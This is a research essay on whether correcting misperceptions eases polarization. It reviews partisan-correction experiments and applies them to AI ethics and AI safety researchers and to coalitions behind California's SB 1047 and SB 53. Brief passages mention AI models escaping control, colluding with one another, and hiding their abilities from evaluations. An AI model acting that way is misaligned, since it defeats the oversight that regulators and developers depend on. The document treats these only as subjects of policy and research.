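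### What perfect knowledge would leave

Imagine that every researcher in both communities knew exactly what the others believed and why. Nobody would think that Hinton was indifferent to discrimination, or that all safety researchers were longtermists. Safety researchers would know their critics' best arguments. Four kinds of dispute would remain:

| Kind | Example | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
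| Forecasts | Will AI outperform people at nearly all work by 2035? | Waiting, and better predictions in the meantime |
| Causal beliefs | Could people stop a very capable system with the wrong goals? | Experiments on weaker systems, though only in part |
| Values | Should help for the worst-off today come before protection for everyone later? | Moral argument or a compromise |
| Power | Should private companies be allowed to build such systems at all? | A political decision |

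Bristow and colleagues think the two communities' values really differ. They describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, aiming to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the ethics agenda as egalitarian or as giving priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Suppose a foundation can pay either to repair an algorithm that wrongly denies benefits to 1,000 poor families, or to cut the chance of a disaster that would kill 8 billion people by one in a million. The second project would save 8,000 lives on average. Two people could accept these numbers and still choose differently, because one counts expected deaths and the other thinks a society must first stop an injustice it is committing now.

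The dispute about power could even grow if people understood each other better. Many safety researchers want companies to wait until someone has solved alignment. Häggström reports that Torres regards superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project, and so objects to it even if it works as intended. Brennan says that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. A safety researcher who heard only about the moratorium might take Torres for an ally, and would discover how much they disagreed only by asking what should happen after alignment was solved.

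## Does correcting misperceptions change attitudes or behaviour?

The AI ethics and AI safety communities would still have real disputes if they understood each other perfectly, but they might be less hostile or more willing to work together. Researchers have tested a version of this idea on other groups, mostly American voters, by telling people what their opponents really think. People who learn that their opponents are less dangerous than they feared often become less willing to break the rules themselves. But they usually don't come to like their opponents much more, and many of the effects fade within weeks.

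### A typical experiment

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. Druckman (2022), in *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy*, used them with 1,384 Democrats and Republicans:

1. Participants guess, on a scale from 0 to 100, how the average supporter of the other party would answer certain questions. One asks how justified that party would be in using violence if it lost the next presidential election.
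2. Some participants, chosen at random, see a table with their guesses beside the true averages from an earlier survey. The control group sees only its own guesses.
3. Everyone answers the same questions about what their own party may do.
4. The researcher compares the two groups. Since chance decided who saw the true figures, any difference too large to be luck must come from the correction.

Druckman's participants guessed that their opponents' support for violence averaged about 43, roughly 30 points too high. Their own support averaged 14.9 in the control group and 9.0 among those who saw the true figures, which is 40% lower but only six points on the scale. Papers on corrections often give the percentage, which can make a small change look large when support was low to begin with.

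Researchers often call this method meta-perception correction. Beyond Conflict's *An Emerging Tool in the Polarization Reduction Toolbox* (2025) is a guide to it for people who work on reducing conflict. The name is slightly misleading, because many of the experiments correct beliefs about what opponents think of violence or elections rather than what those opponents think of the participant's own group.

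### Violence and undemocratic practices

Druckman took his questions about violence from Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022), *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*. In the first two of its four studies, Democrats and Republicans overestimated the other party's support for violence, or willingness to take part in it, by 245% to 442%. In the other two, participants who saw the true figures became less supportive of violence and less willing to take part. Druckman puts the reductions at 29% to 44%. The correction had the largest effect on the people who had been most wrong, as we would expect if the misperception contributed to their support for violence.

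The likely explanation is that people support violence or cheating partly in self-defence. A Republican who expects Democrats to ignore an election they lose has little reason to insist that her own party accept defeat. *Positive beliefs about cross-partisan empathy can strengthen Americans’ support for democracy* (Santos, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the start of the Peloponnesian War. According to historians, neither Athens nor Sparta wanted to fight, but each became convinced that the other was about to attack. Someone who learns that most of her opponents reject violence loses one reason for supporting it.

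Corrections have also worked outside the United States. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes an experiment in which Jewish and Arab citizens opposed violence more strongly after learning that the vast majority of the other group opposed it. Druckman cites a 2021 paper by Ruggeri and colleagues, who tested a correction in 26 countries and found that it worked in 25.

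Most participants in this research are ordinary voters, but politicians misjudge the other party too. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (Druckman, Kang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 534 state legislators in the summer of 2022 about undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept the results of a lost election. The legislators' own support averaged 11 out of 100, and the public's averaged 26. The legislators guessed 48 for voters of the other party and 19 for voters of their own, which was slightly too low.

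Seeing the true figures for the other party reduced the legislators' own support for undemocratic practices from 11.3 to 7.8. Their animosity towards the other party fell from 64.4 to 59.6, but this change was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.06). Their support for violence did not change significantly.

This experiment comes closest to testing people who shape AI policy, but its evidence is limited. Each of the four experimental groups had only about 130 legislators, and even the result on undemocratic practices (P = 0.03) would not be statistically significant after a strict adjustment for testing three outcomes. Only 7.8% of the legislators invited took part. They also learned about voters, whom they know mainly through polls and campaigns, whereas AI researchers in a similar experiment would learn about other researchers. Druckman and colleagues suspect that legislators have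 similar ideas about the other party's voters and its politicians, but they didn't test this.

### Dislike

Mernyk and colleagues found that their correction reduced support for violence but had no effect on affective polarization, or dislike of opponents. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* gives a reason to expect such an effect. It argues that people who think their opponents hold extreme views conclude that they are violent or callous, so more accurate information should improve their opinion of their opponents' character.

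The largest test compared corrections with other ways of reducing hostility. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, invited academics and campaigners to submit ideas and received 252. With the help of 29 experts they chose 25, then tested them all in one online experiment with 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. In the control group, animosity towards the other party averaged 68.1 out of 100, support for undemocratic practices 26.5 and support for violence 10.8. These are some of the changes the treatments produced:

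| Treatment | Outcome | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| True figures on opponents' support for undemocratic practices | Undemocratic practices | −5.8 |
| The same | Violence | −1.6 |
| Video of people learning that opponents are less extreme and hostile than they thought | Undemocratic practices | −2.2 |
| The same | Violence | −2.8 |
| Chatbot quiz on where the two parties stand on policies | Animosity | −3.3 |
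| Video of people with opposing politics getting on well | Animosity | −10.5 |
| Text saying that most people in both parties are tired of political conflict | Animosity | −10.2 |

Corrections had the largest effects on both undemocratic practices and violence. But the four treatments that reduced animosity most showed sympathetic people from the other side or emphasised an identity that both parties shared. The correction that reduced animosity most ranked fifth. It was the video in which viewers watched members of both parties react to the truth, so its effect may have come partly from seeing those people rather than from learning the figures.

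The chatbot quiz was the treatment most like a correction of false polarization. Participants guessed where Democrats and Republicans stood on various issues, then learned how far apart the two groups really were. Another treatment showed people how much the two parties' views overlapped on eight policies, and reduced animosity by 3.4 points. Both reduced animosity less than the average treatment, which reduced it by 5.0 points. Neither significantly reduced support for undemocratic practices or violence. Learning that opponents are closer on policy than they thought seems to affect people less than learning that opponents won't cheat or attack.

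Voelkel and colleagues conclude that a correction should be expected to change only attitudes related to what it corrects. Even those attitudes may not change. One of their corrections told people that the average opponent would not accept extreme events, such as many deaths from COVID-19, in return for a better chance of winning the next election. It reduced animosity more than the average treatment but increased support for undemocratic practices. The text about people tired of conflict also increased that support, although it was one of the most effective treatments for reducing animosity.

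Support for undemocratic practices therefore doesn't simply rise and fall with dislike. Across the 25 treatments, the correlation between the effects on the two was only 0.25, and the correlation between the effects on dislike and violence was about zero. Academics who study polarization had predicted 0.46 for both.

In the megastudy, treatments that reduced animosity also tended to reduce opposition to cooperation between the parties (a correlation of 0.60). If AI researchers avoid the other community because they dislike it, then meeting likeable members or being reminded of a shared cause might help more than statistics about policy views. The Dartmouth study also supports this, since students judged a similar college more kindly after being reminded of what the two had in common. But voters in the megastudy only said whether they wanted politicians to work together, which is easier than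 working with an opponent themselves.

### Changes in behaviour

People can easily say in a survey that they have become more tolerant, especially if they have just learned that they misjudged the other side and want to seem reasonable. Researchers have therefore also looked at what participants do with money and time.

Voelkel and colleagues gave each participant 50 cents to share with a stranger from the other party. The control group gave away an average of 17.6 cents, and the 25 treatments raised this by an average of 2.2 cents. Treatments that made people report warmer feelings also tended to make them more generous, so people probably weren't reporting warmer feelings just to be polite.

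*Can Knowing the Truth Bring Us Closer Together* (Frawley-Panyard, 2026) describes a newer experiment by Alain Cohn and Qingyi Wang at the University of Michigan, which measured beliefs, feelings and behaviour separately. They first gave Democrats and Republicans tasks that measured cognitive ability and trustworthiness, and found no meaningful difference between the parties. Participants nevertheless rated their own party about 20% higher on both. Learning the results reduced this perceived advantage by more than 60%, but people still felt much warmer towards their own party.

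Cohn and Wang also asked how much money participants would want for a ten-minute anonymous chat. Without the correction, they wanted about $1 more to talk to someone from the other party than to someone from their own. The correction narrowed that difference by about 30 cents, or 30%. People may therefore become a little more willing to talk to opponents without liking them much more.

However, an anonymous chat doesn't put anyone's reputation at risk, whereas an AI researcher who signs a letter with people her colleagues distrust may have to defend the decision for months. None of these experiments measured whether people took part in violence, how they voted, or whether they joined a political alliance, so the evidence on behaviour covers only small, private choices.

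### After the experiment

Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 of their participants again about two weeks later to see whether the effects of ten of the most effective treatments had lasted. On average, the effect on animosity had shrunk to 32% of its original size, and the effect on support for undemocratic practices to 7%. If the best correction faded at the average rate, its effect on support for undemocratic practices would have fallen from 5.8 points to 0.4.

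The effect on support for violence lasted better, at 53% of its original size. This makes the megastudy easier to reconcile with Mernyk and colleagues, who found that willingness to take part in violence was still reduced after a month. Opponents' rejection of violence is a simple and surprising fact, so people may remember it. The effect in the megastudy was small even at first, though.

Repeating a treatment may not make its effect last. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combines the results of 77 treatments for partisan animosity from 25 published studies. On average, the treatments reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks. The paper also reports two large new experiments, in which neither giving people several treatments in one sitting nor repeating them later produced substantially larger or longer-lasting effects.

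These treatments were short and online. Months of work with someone from the other side might have a different effect, because that person would keep providing new evidence about what the other side is like. But a newsletter that periodically reminded AI researchers of the true figures would resemble the booster shots and probably achieve little.

### When someone disputes the figures

In politics, somebody will usually challenge the true figures, because parties benefit when voters think badly of their opponents. Ordinary correction experiments leave this out, so Druckman gave two more groups the correction along with a reason to doubt it.

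One group read that polls can be unreliable and that the polls before the 2020 presidential election had been unusually poor. The other read evidence that made the opposing party look worse. For example, Democrats read about a poll in which most Republicans said that the people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 were protecting democracy.

| Group | Support for violence | Support for undemocratic practices |
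|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.9 | 27.9 |
| Correction | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Correction and doubts about polls | 14.5 | 26.1 |
| Correction and competing evidence | 12.8 | 24.4 |

The doubts about polls removed nearly all of the correction's effect. The competing evidence removed about two thirds of it, leaving a small reduction in support for undemocratic practices that was only just statistically significant.

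Druckman concluded that corrections are not a robust remedy, but his experiment can't fully separate two explanations for the second result, because no group saw the competing evidence without the correction. On its own, that evidence might have raised support above the control group's level, in which case the correction still helped by offsetting it. This explanation is less convincing for the first result, since a warning about polls gives nobody a new reason to favour violence.

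Participants who changed their minds again may also have been rational. The competing evidence came from real surveys, and people who see two conflicting accounts of their opponents have good reason to trust each account less. A correction is more likely to last if it holds up against competing evidence.

### Did the misperception cause the attitude?

Dias and Lelkes, two of the researchers behind the token task, doubt that misperceptions cause much hostility. Their paper with four others, *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (Dias, Aarslew and colleagues, 2024), gives three kinds of evidence.

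Dias and colleagues first examined surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly, with a sample of 9,810. Participants' perceptions of the other party varied greatly from one survey to the next. The researchers infer that people hold these perceptions too weakly for them to be an important cause of hostility, and that for many people, ordinary changes in perception would outweigh a correction within a month.

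This inference may go too far. People can have a stable impression that their opponents are dangerous without having a fixed number in mind, so they may answer 70 one month and 50 the next. A correction might still change that impression, although researchers would have trouble detecting the change from a single guess.

Dias and colleagues then combined 67 statistical tests from 12 studies in eight papers, and judged the existing evidence for corrections to be weak. Finally, they ran new experiments with 2,846 Americans. These changed participants' beliefs about the other party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices, but this had no consistent effect on participants' animosity or their own support for violence or undemocratic practices.

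Three beliefs and three outcomes make nine combinations, and the belief and the outcome concern the same thing in only one of them. An inconsistent pattern is therefore close to what Voelkel and colleagues would expect. The sample was also much smaller than the megastudy's, so it could have missed effects of one or two points. But anyone who hopes that correcting one mistake will improve relations in general should take the result seriously, because the other eight combinations tested roughly that idea.

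Other evidence suggests that the link between misperception and attitude differs between groups. Santos and colleagues surveyed 851 Democrats and Republicans, and both groups greatly overestimated their opponents' support for undemocratic practices. Republicans who overestimated it more also tended to support such practices more, but Democrats' errors were not significantly related to their own views. Even the Republican result could mean that people who approve of these practices assume that others do too.

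People may also be responding to their own side. In the survey of legislators, support for undemocratic practices was more closely related to what legislators thought their own party's voters wanted (a correlation of 0.53) than to what they thought the other party's voters wanted (0.31). *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* reports that You and Lee found that partisans felt pressure to hate the other party, and also tried correcting that impression. Participants who learned that their own side was less hostile than they thought became less hostile themselves and supported violence less. One of the studies was only a pilot experiment, but the idea is plausible, because someone who criticises opponents mainly to fit in can stop once she knows that her friends won't mind.

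### What could transfer to AI researchers

None of these experiments involved AI researchers. Correcting misperceptions between the ethics and safety communities would also require data on what members of each actually believe, which nobody appears to have collected. The American results can still help researchers decide which attitudes a correction might change and how to test for those changes.

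Correcting misperceptions is most likely to change attitudes that depend on what people expect from the other community. Suppose an ethics researcher refuses to support a joint bill because she thinks safety groups will abandon its rules on discrimination as soon as they get the rules they want. If a survey showed that most safety researchers would oppose abandoning those rules, she would have less reason to refuse. The survey would be less likely to change her estimate of the risk of extinction, which doesn't depend on how safety researchers behave. In the eight-week adversarial collaboration, understanding the other side's arguments hardly changed anyone's forecasts.

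Accurate information might not reassure AI researchers, however. Nearly all of Druckman's participants had exaggerated their opponents' support for violence, so the true figures made almost everyone less worried. AI researchers may have a better idea of each other's views, and some may underestimate the gap. An honest experimenter would have to correct that error too, so an ethics researcher who assumed that safety researchers cared about discrimination as much as she did could learn that they ranked it far below loss of control and become more hostile.

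Researchers would probably also challenge the figures more readily than voters do. Criticising methods is part of their job, and critics of the AI Impacts survey objected to its sample, its questions and its funders. If 5% of those invited answered a survey of the two communities, anyone who disliked the results could say that only the moderates had answered. They could also cite hostile posts by well-known people as evidence against the results. People from both communities could reduce this problem by designing the survey together and agreeing in advance on what counts as a fair sample.

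The people who most need a correction may never read it. Santos and colleagues found that many partisans had little interest in their opponents' views. In one experiment's control group, the most common curiosity rating was 0 on a scale from 0 to 100. Other participants read that understanding opponents makes people more persuasive, then wrote a message explaining this to someone on their own side. Their average curiosity was 45, compared with 36 in the control group. In a later experiment, people who had learned about these benefits chose to find out how much their opponents supported democracy, which reduced their own support for undemocratic practices. Advocates in either AI community might read a survey of the other if they expected it to help them win an argument.

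An experiment on AI researchers would have to be small, which limits what it could detect. Suppose 400 people took part, half of them saw a correction, and their answers varied as much as those in the megastudy did on undemocratic practices. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 6.5 points, but the best correction in the megastudy reduced support for those practices by 5.8 points. Asking participants for their attitudes both before and after the correction would make smaller effects detectable. It would also make the purpose of the experiment more obvious, so participants might give the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

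For that reason, the experimenters should also measure something that takes participants time or effort. They could offer everyone a half-hour call with a researcher from the other community and record who accepts. Six months later, they could check who had cited work from the other field, joined one of its workshops or started a project with one of its members. If people who saw the correction gave friendlier answers but were no more likely to do any of these things, the correction would have little value for a coalition.

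A correction within one community would be easier to try, because some of the figures already exist. The AE Studio survey found that alignment researchers underestimated their colleagues' interest in involving other disciplines. Experimenters would first need to repeat the survey with more senior people. If the result held, they could show it to a random half of a new group of safety researchers, then offer everyone an introduction to an ethics researcher. Those who saw the result and had kept their interest in other fields to themselves would learn that many colleagues shared it.

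## What has brought the two communities into policy coalitions, and what has kept them apart?

People who worry about very different AI harms have already campaigned together, and those campaigns provide some evidence about whether misperception was the main obstacle to cooperation.

### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

Political allies may need to understand each other before they can work together. Because legislators amend a bill many times, a privacy group that thinks safety advocates secretly serve AI companies will expect those advocates to trade away the privacy clauses. On this view, false polarization prevents coalitions, and correcting it would help them form.

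On a rival account, allies only need to want the same measure. They don't have to agree on which AI risks are worse, or even like each other. A safety researcher might support a law protecting whistleblowers so that engineers can report a model that could help someone build a weapon, while an ethics researcher might support it so that staff can report a biased hiring tool.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the second account to AI two years before the quarrel over the pause letter. They borrowed the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it means agreeing on a practical decision while setting aside disagreement about the theory behind it. They think such agreements suit issues that need action now but involve disputes nobody is likely to resolve soon. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

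They suggest four areas of AI policy where this could work: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, protection against disinformation, and limits on tools for monitoring and manipulating people. Someone concerned with present harms may want limits on these tools because companies profit from personal data, while a longtermist may want them because a government could use the tools to lock in its values for centuries.

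Stix and Maas also argue from history that united experts have more influence. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and missed a chance to shape policy. Biologists set shared standards for recombinant DNA at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles helped bring about a 1972 arms control treaty. But the missile scientists shared a theory of nuclear deterrence, and most people at Asilomar belonged to one field, so these cases don't show that experts can unite without shared beliefs.

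The order of events can help distinguish the two accounts. If people came to think better of each other before they formed a coalition, that change may have made the coalition possible. If their opinions improved only afterwards, or never, wanting the same policy was probably enough to bring them together.

### California's SB 1047

In early 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill about the largest AI models. Developers would have had to test models that cost more than $100 million to train, take precautions against catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons, and be able to shut the models down. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, sets out what each of the three sponsoring organisations wanted:

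| Sponsor | Main concern | What it emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Catastrophic risk | Precautions against severe harm, including models that copy themselves |
| Encode Justice | Young people's interests in AI policy | Testing, security and monitoring of the largest models |
| Economic Security California Action | Concentrated economic power | Fair prices for computing power, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate |

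The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post from the safety side, credits the economic group with this idea and guesses that "someone made some kind of deal" to put both wish lists in one bill. A deal like this requires even less common ground than an incompletely theorized agreement, because the two sides don't have to want the same clause.

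However, the economic group also had its own reason to support the safety rules. Its director, Teri Olle, said in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) that the bill was about who sets the safety standards, and that the people who currently set them could "fit in a minivan". Many ethics researchers also complain that too few people hold this power.

The committee's early list of 41 supporters was mostly safety groups and technology firms, and included no civil rights or privacy organisation. The coalition later grew to include several unions, the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation, according to the sponsors' press release quoted in *SB 1047 Was Vetoed but Public Commentary Now Can Assist*.

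Some of these allies had little interest in catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to the governor mainly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs. Consumer Watchdog wanted to avoid repeating the failure to regulate social media. According to Dean Ball, a policy writer critical of the bill, some of the actors who supported it dismissed the possibility of an AI catastrophe, the central claim of the safety campaign they had joined.

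### Those who stayed out

Other people concerned with present harms thought SB 1047 addressed the wrong problem. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reports that Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thought legislators were focusing too much on existential risk and too little on discrimination. She would have preferred them to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations. She objected to the bill's priorities, so learning that safety researchers also disliked discrimination might not have changed her mind.

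Many groups were working on a different bill, AB 2930, which would have required companies to assess automated decision tools for discrimination and to tell people when one was helping to make an important decision about them. In a letter published by Consumer Reports (2024), worker, consumer and civil rights organisations offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Legislators instead weakened and then shelved it, while SB 1047 received "far more policy attention", according to IAPP's *A View From DC*.

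AB 2930 might have failed even without SB 1047, though its failure fits the distraction hypothesis. A similar bill from the same legislator, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had stalled in 2023, before SB 1047 existed. To show that SB 1047 was responsible, critics would need evidence that legislators or campaigners gave up on AB 2930 to work on SB 1047.

The distraction argument was also useful to people who opposed SB 1047 for other reasons. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus quotes Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, complaining that the bill largely ignored "demonstrable AI risks like misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes". She also argued that the science of AI safety was too young to regulate. Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, agreed that SB 1047 was too narrow but wanted the governor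 to sign it.

The bill passed both houses by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

### A shared opponent and a change of mind

Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. In Aguirre (2024), *Statement Veto of SB 1047*, the head of the Future of Life Institute blamed companies that "believe they should play by their own rules". A union or consumer group could agree with that statement without accepting that AI might cause extinction.

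A shared opponent can't fully explain the coalitions, because the same companies existed in 2023 and the two communities did not unite against them then. Critics of the pause letter said that talk of doomsday helped those companies. That accusation became harder to defend when the companies spent months fighting a bill that safety advocates had sponsored.

Astral Codex Ten makes this argument and suggests that socialists who had considered safety advocates "tech company stooges" became more willing to treat them as allies. It cites sympathetic articles in two left-wing magazines, *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*. If this is right, perceptions changed during the fight over the bill, not before it, and the alliance corrected a misperception without depending on someone else to correct it.

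The evidence for this change is thin. Astral Codex Ten supported the bill and relied partly on anonymous sources. It also acknowledges that the *Jacobin* article was by Lovely, who is an effective altruist. The editor of *Current Affairs* changed his mind about AI, but said it was because he had used the technology and found it powerful. Neither magazine represents AI ethics researchers, and no survey measured opinions of safety advocates before and after the fight.

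### A broader coalition for a narrower law

After the veto, some safety advocates considered seeking more allies. Rob Wiblin, the host of a podcast associated with effective altruism, asked whether they should join a "popular front" behind one large bill that would also cover AI ethics, disinformation and the concerns of unions and actors. Ball warned in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that this would turn AI safety into another anti-technology movement. He suggested separate, smaller measures, such as audits, transparency rules or whistleblower protections.

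The coalition behind Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was closer to Wiblin's idea, though the bill's contents were closer to Ball's. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists more than 50 registered supporters, including safety groups such as Redwood Research, as well as Oakland Privacy, Common Sense Media, the state's union federation and the AI company Anthropic. Bauer-Kahan, the author of AB 2930, chaired the committee, which had approved an earlier version of the bill by 10 votes to 0. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto.

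Comparing this list with the early one for SB 1047 would exaggerate the coalition's growth, because many unions and civic groups had joined by the end of that first campaign. The second list also doesn't include the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute or the Algorithmic Justice League. Their absence doesn't mean they opposed the bill, since national organisations often take no position on state legislation. But the safety researchers' partners in the coalition were mostly advocates for workers, children and privacy, not the academics they had quarrelled with in 2023.

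The child-safety groups supported SB 53 although it barely covers the harms they work on. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a mass-casualty weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that harmed thousands of teenagers one at a time would not normally meet this definition. Encode AI (2025) and more than 20 other groups said they supported the bill to avoid repeating the mistake of leaving social media unregulated for over a decade. They seem to have wanted to establish that legislators can regulate AI companies at all.

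Both communities also had reasons to want whistleblower protection. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024) connects a call for such protection by Daniel Kokotajlo and other AI company employees with protests at Google in 2021, after the company dismissed Gebru and Mitchell, the leaders of its Ethical AI team. Ethics researchers who remember those dismissals and safety researchers who fear secret projects can easily support the same whistleblower clause.

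The two communities can agree on the principle of protecting whistleblowers, but the wording of SB 53's final clause mainly serves safety researchers. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and protects them when they report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53. Someone who found that a model discriminated against Black patients would have to rely on California's general whistleblower laws.

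### The 99–1 vote

In the summer of 2025, both communities faced a threat from a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Republicans in Congress had included in President Trump's tax and spending bill. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues explain in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that states passing such regulation would have lost access to $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure. The moratorium would have discouraged both safety laws such as SB 53 and laws against algorithmic discrimination. The AI Now Institute and Encode both opposed it.

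On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Its critics had to agree on very little to oppose it. A civil rights group and a safety group could each defend a state's right to pass the law that group preferred without accepting the other's. But people trying to pass a new law have to agree on its contents.

There is no sign that the two communities had to think better of each other before opposing the moratorium together, and their opposition may not have decided the result. State attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors also opposed it, and had their own powers to defend. The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium, since even Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

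### The statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement much shorter than its pause letter. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. They mentioned extinction and also threats to jobs, civil liberties and dignity.

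Bengio and Hinton signed, and so did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, an adviser to Presidents Obama and Biden. Bannon and Rice probably didn't need to think better of each other to sign. Their signatures show that opponents can share a demand, but signing takes much less work than negotiating a bill for months. Many of the other well-known signatories were safety researchers or public figures outside both communities, so the list is weak evidence about relations between the two.

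The conditions for lifting the ban could also divide its supporters. Stix and Maas warn that incompletely theorized agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out when they will stop applying. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was controllable, many safety researchers might accept building it, but Torres, who objects to the project even if it works as intended, would not. This difference has no practical effect for now, because scientists have reached no such agreement and AI companies are still trying to build more capable systems.

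### Voters' pressure on legislators

Legislators also respond to voters, and American voters of both parties want AI regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults that June.

| Survey | Statement | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
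|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Verasight | Companies should have to disclose safety test results | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Verasight | Independent parties should review the most powerful models | 91% | 87% | 4 points |
| Verasight | Government should be able to block a risky AI system | 83% | 80% | 3 points |

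The questions probably account for much of the difference between the surveys. Someone who says the government has done too little is criticising its record, which a Republican may hesitate to do while Trump is president. Supporting safety tests doesn't require criticising him. When a survey doesn't mention costs or objections, it's also easy to agree that companies should disclose test results.

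Naming a politician can also change how people respond to a proposal. Verasight asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Among Republicans, 59% supported it when the question didn't mention its author, but 48% did when the question named Senator Bernie Sanders. A coalition may therefore lose support if voters associate its proposal with one party.

According to Astral Codex Ten, opponents of SB 1047 published a poll with a biased description of the bill. People from both sides then agreed on a fairer question, and Californians supported the bill by 62% to 25%, but Newsom vetoed it.

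These polls help explain why politicians from both parties might support regulation, but they don't measure the gap between the ethics and safety communities, because neither party corresponds to either community. Voters can also share both communities' concerns. In April 2025, Eichen and colleagues found that 65% of Americans expected AI to increase the spread of false information and 56% worried that it would threaten humanity's future.

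### Bridges built on purpose

Some researchers want cooperation that lasts longer than a campaign for a single bill. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) runs a conference and publishes proceedings for people from both communities. Roytburg and Miller, whose study of co-authorship appeared there in July 2026, describe the association as "explicitly positioned at the intersection of safety, ethics, and alignment". The conference gives the two communities a place to meet, but attendees can still go to separate sessions.

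Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose joint research problems instead. They distinguish these from attempts to merge the communities or reconcile their worldviews, which they think may be neither possible nor desirable. This is close to an incompletely theorized agreement in research, since two people can study the same problem without agreeing on why it matters. They identify five opportunities:

- **Evaluation:** Work out what tests of AI systems can and can't prove. Researchers in both fields complain that benchmarks often don't measure what their designers claim.
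- **Conflicting safeguards:** Find out when one protection weakens another. For example, some methods for making a language model less toxic have also biased it against marginalised groups.
- **Open models:** Weigh the danger of misuse when anyone can download a model against the power that companies gain when nobody can.
- **Many systems at once:** Study how AI systems that are safe individually could collude or fail together.
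- **Public oversight:** Design audits and incident reporting that still work when companies and countries are racing each other.

A shared account of how to evaluate models would be useful for SB 53, under which developers publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk. A safety researcher might ask whether a test would detect a model that was hiding its abilities, while an ethics researcher might ask whom the test left out. A company that satisfied only one of them could still publish a misleading report.

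Work on public oversight is less balanced. Among the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as bridging the fields, 13 of the 38 by safety researchers discussed it, compared with 1 of the 21 by ethics researchers. But 7 of the 26 confrontational ethics papers discussed it. Ethics researchers who care about oversight may be more likely to write against the safety community than to try to bridge the fields, though there are too few papers to be sure.

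The list is a reasonable research agenda but weak evidence that collaboration will work. It comes from the 163 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not class as disengaged. A language model sorted the papers' contents into themes, and nobody checked the sorting independently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect joint problems to bring the communities closer over time, but they haven't tested this. They suggest joint doctoral programmes and shared teams that look for faults in AI systems. Researchers could test the idea by surveying people before and after they joined such a programme, and comparing them with similar people who didn't.

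### What coalitions cost

Critics of coalitions fear that they will weaken each side's demands. SB 53 lost several provisions before it passed:

| Provision | Earlier version | Version of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue above which the full rules apply | $100 million | $500 million |
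| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |

The committee's analysis attributes these changes to opponents' concerns, so the coalition probably didn't cause them. Eleveld likewise attributes the changes to SB 1047 to its opponents, writing in *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* that the technology lobby had "severely weakened it". A larger coalition might have resisted the lobby better, but it could also have accepted more concessions to keep Anthropic's support or avoid another veto.

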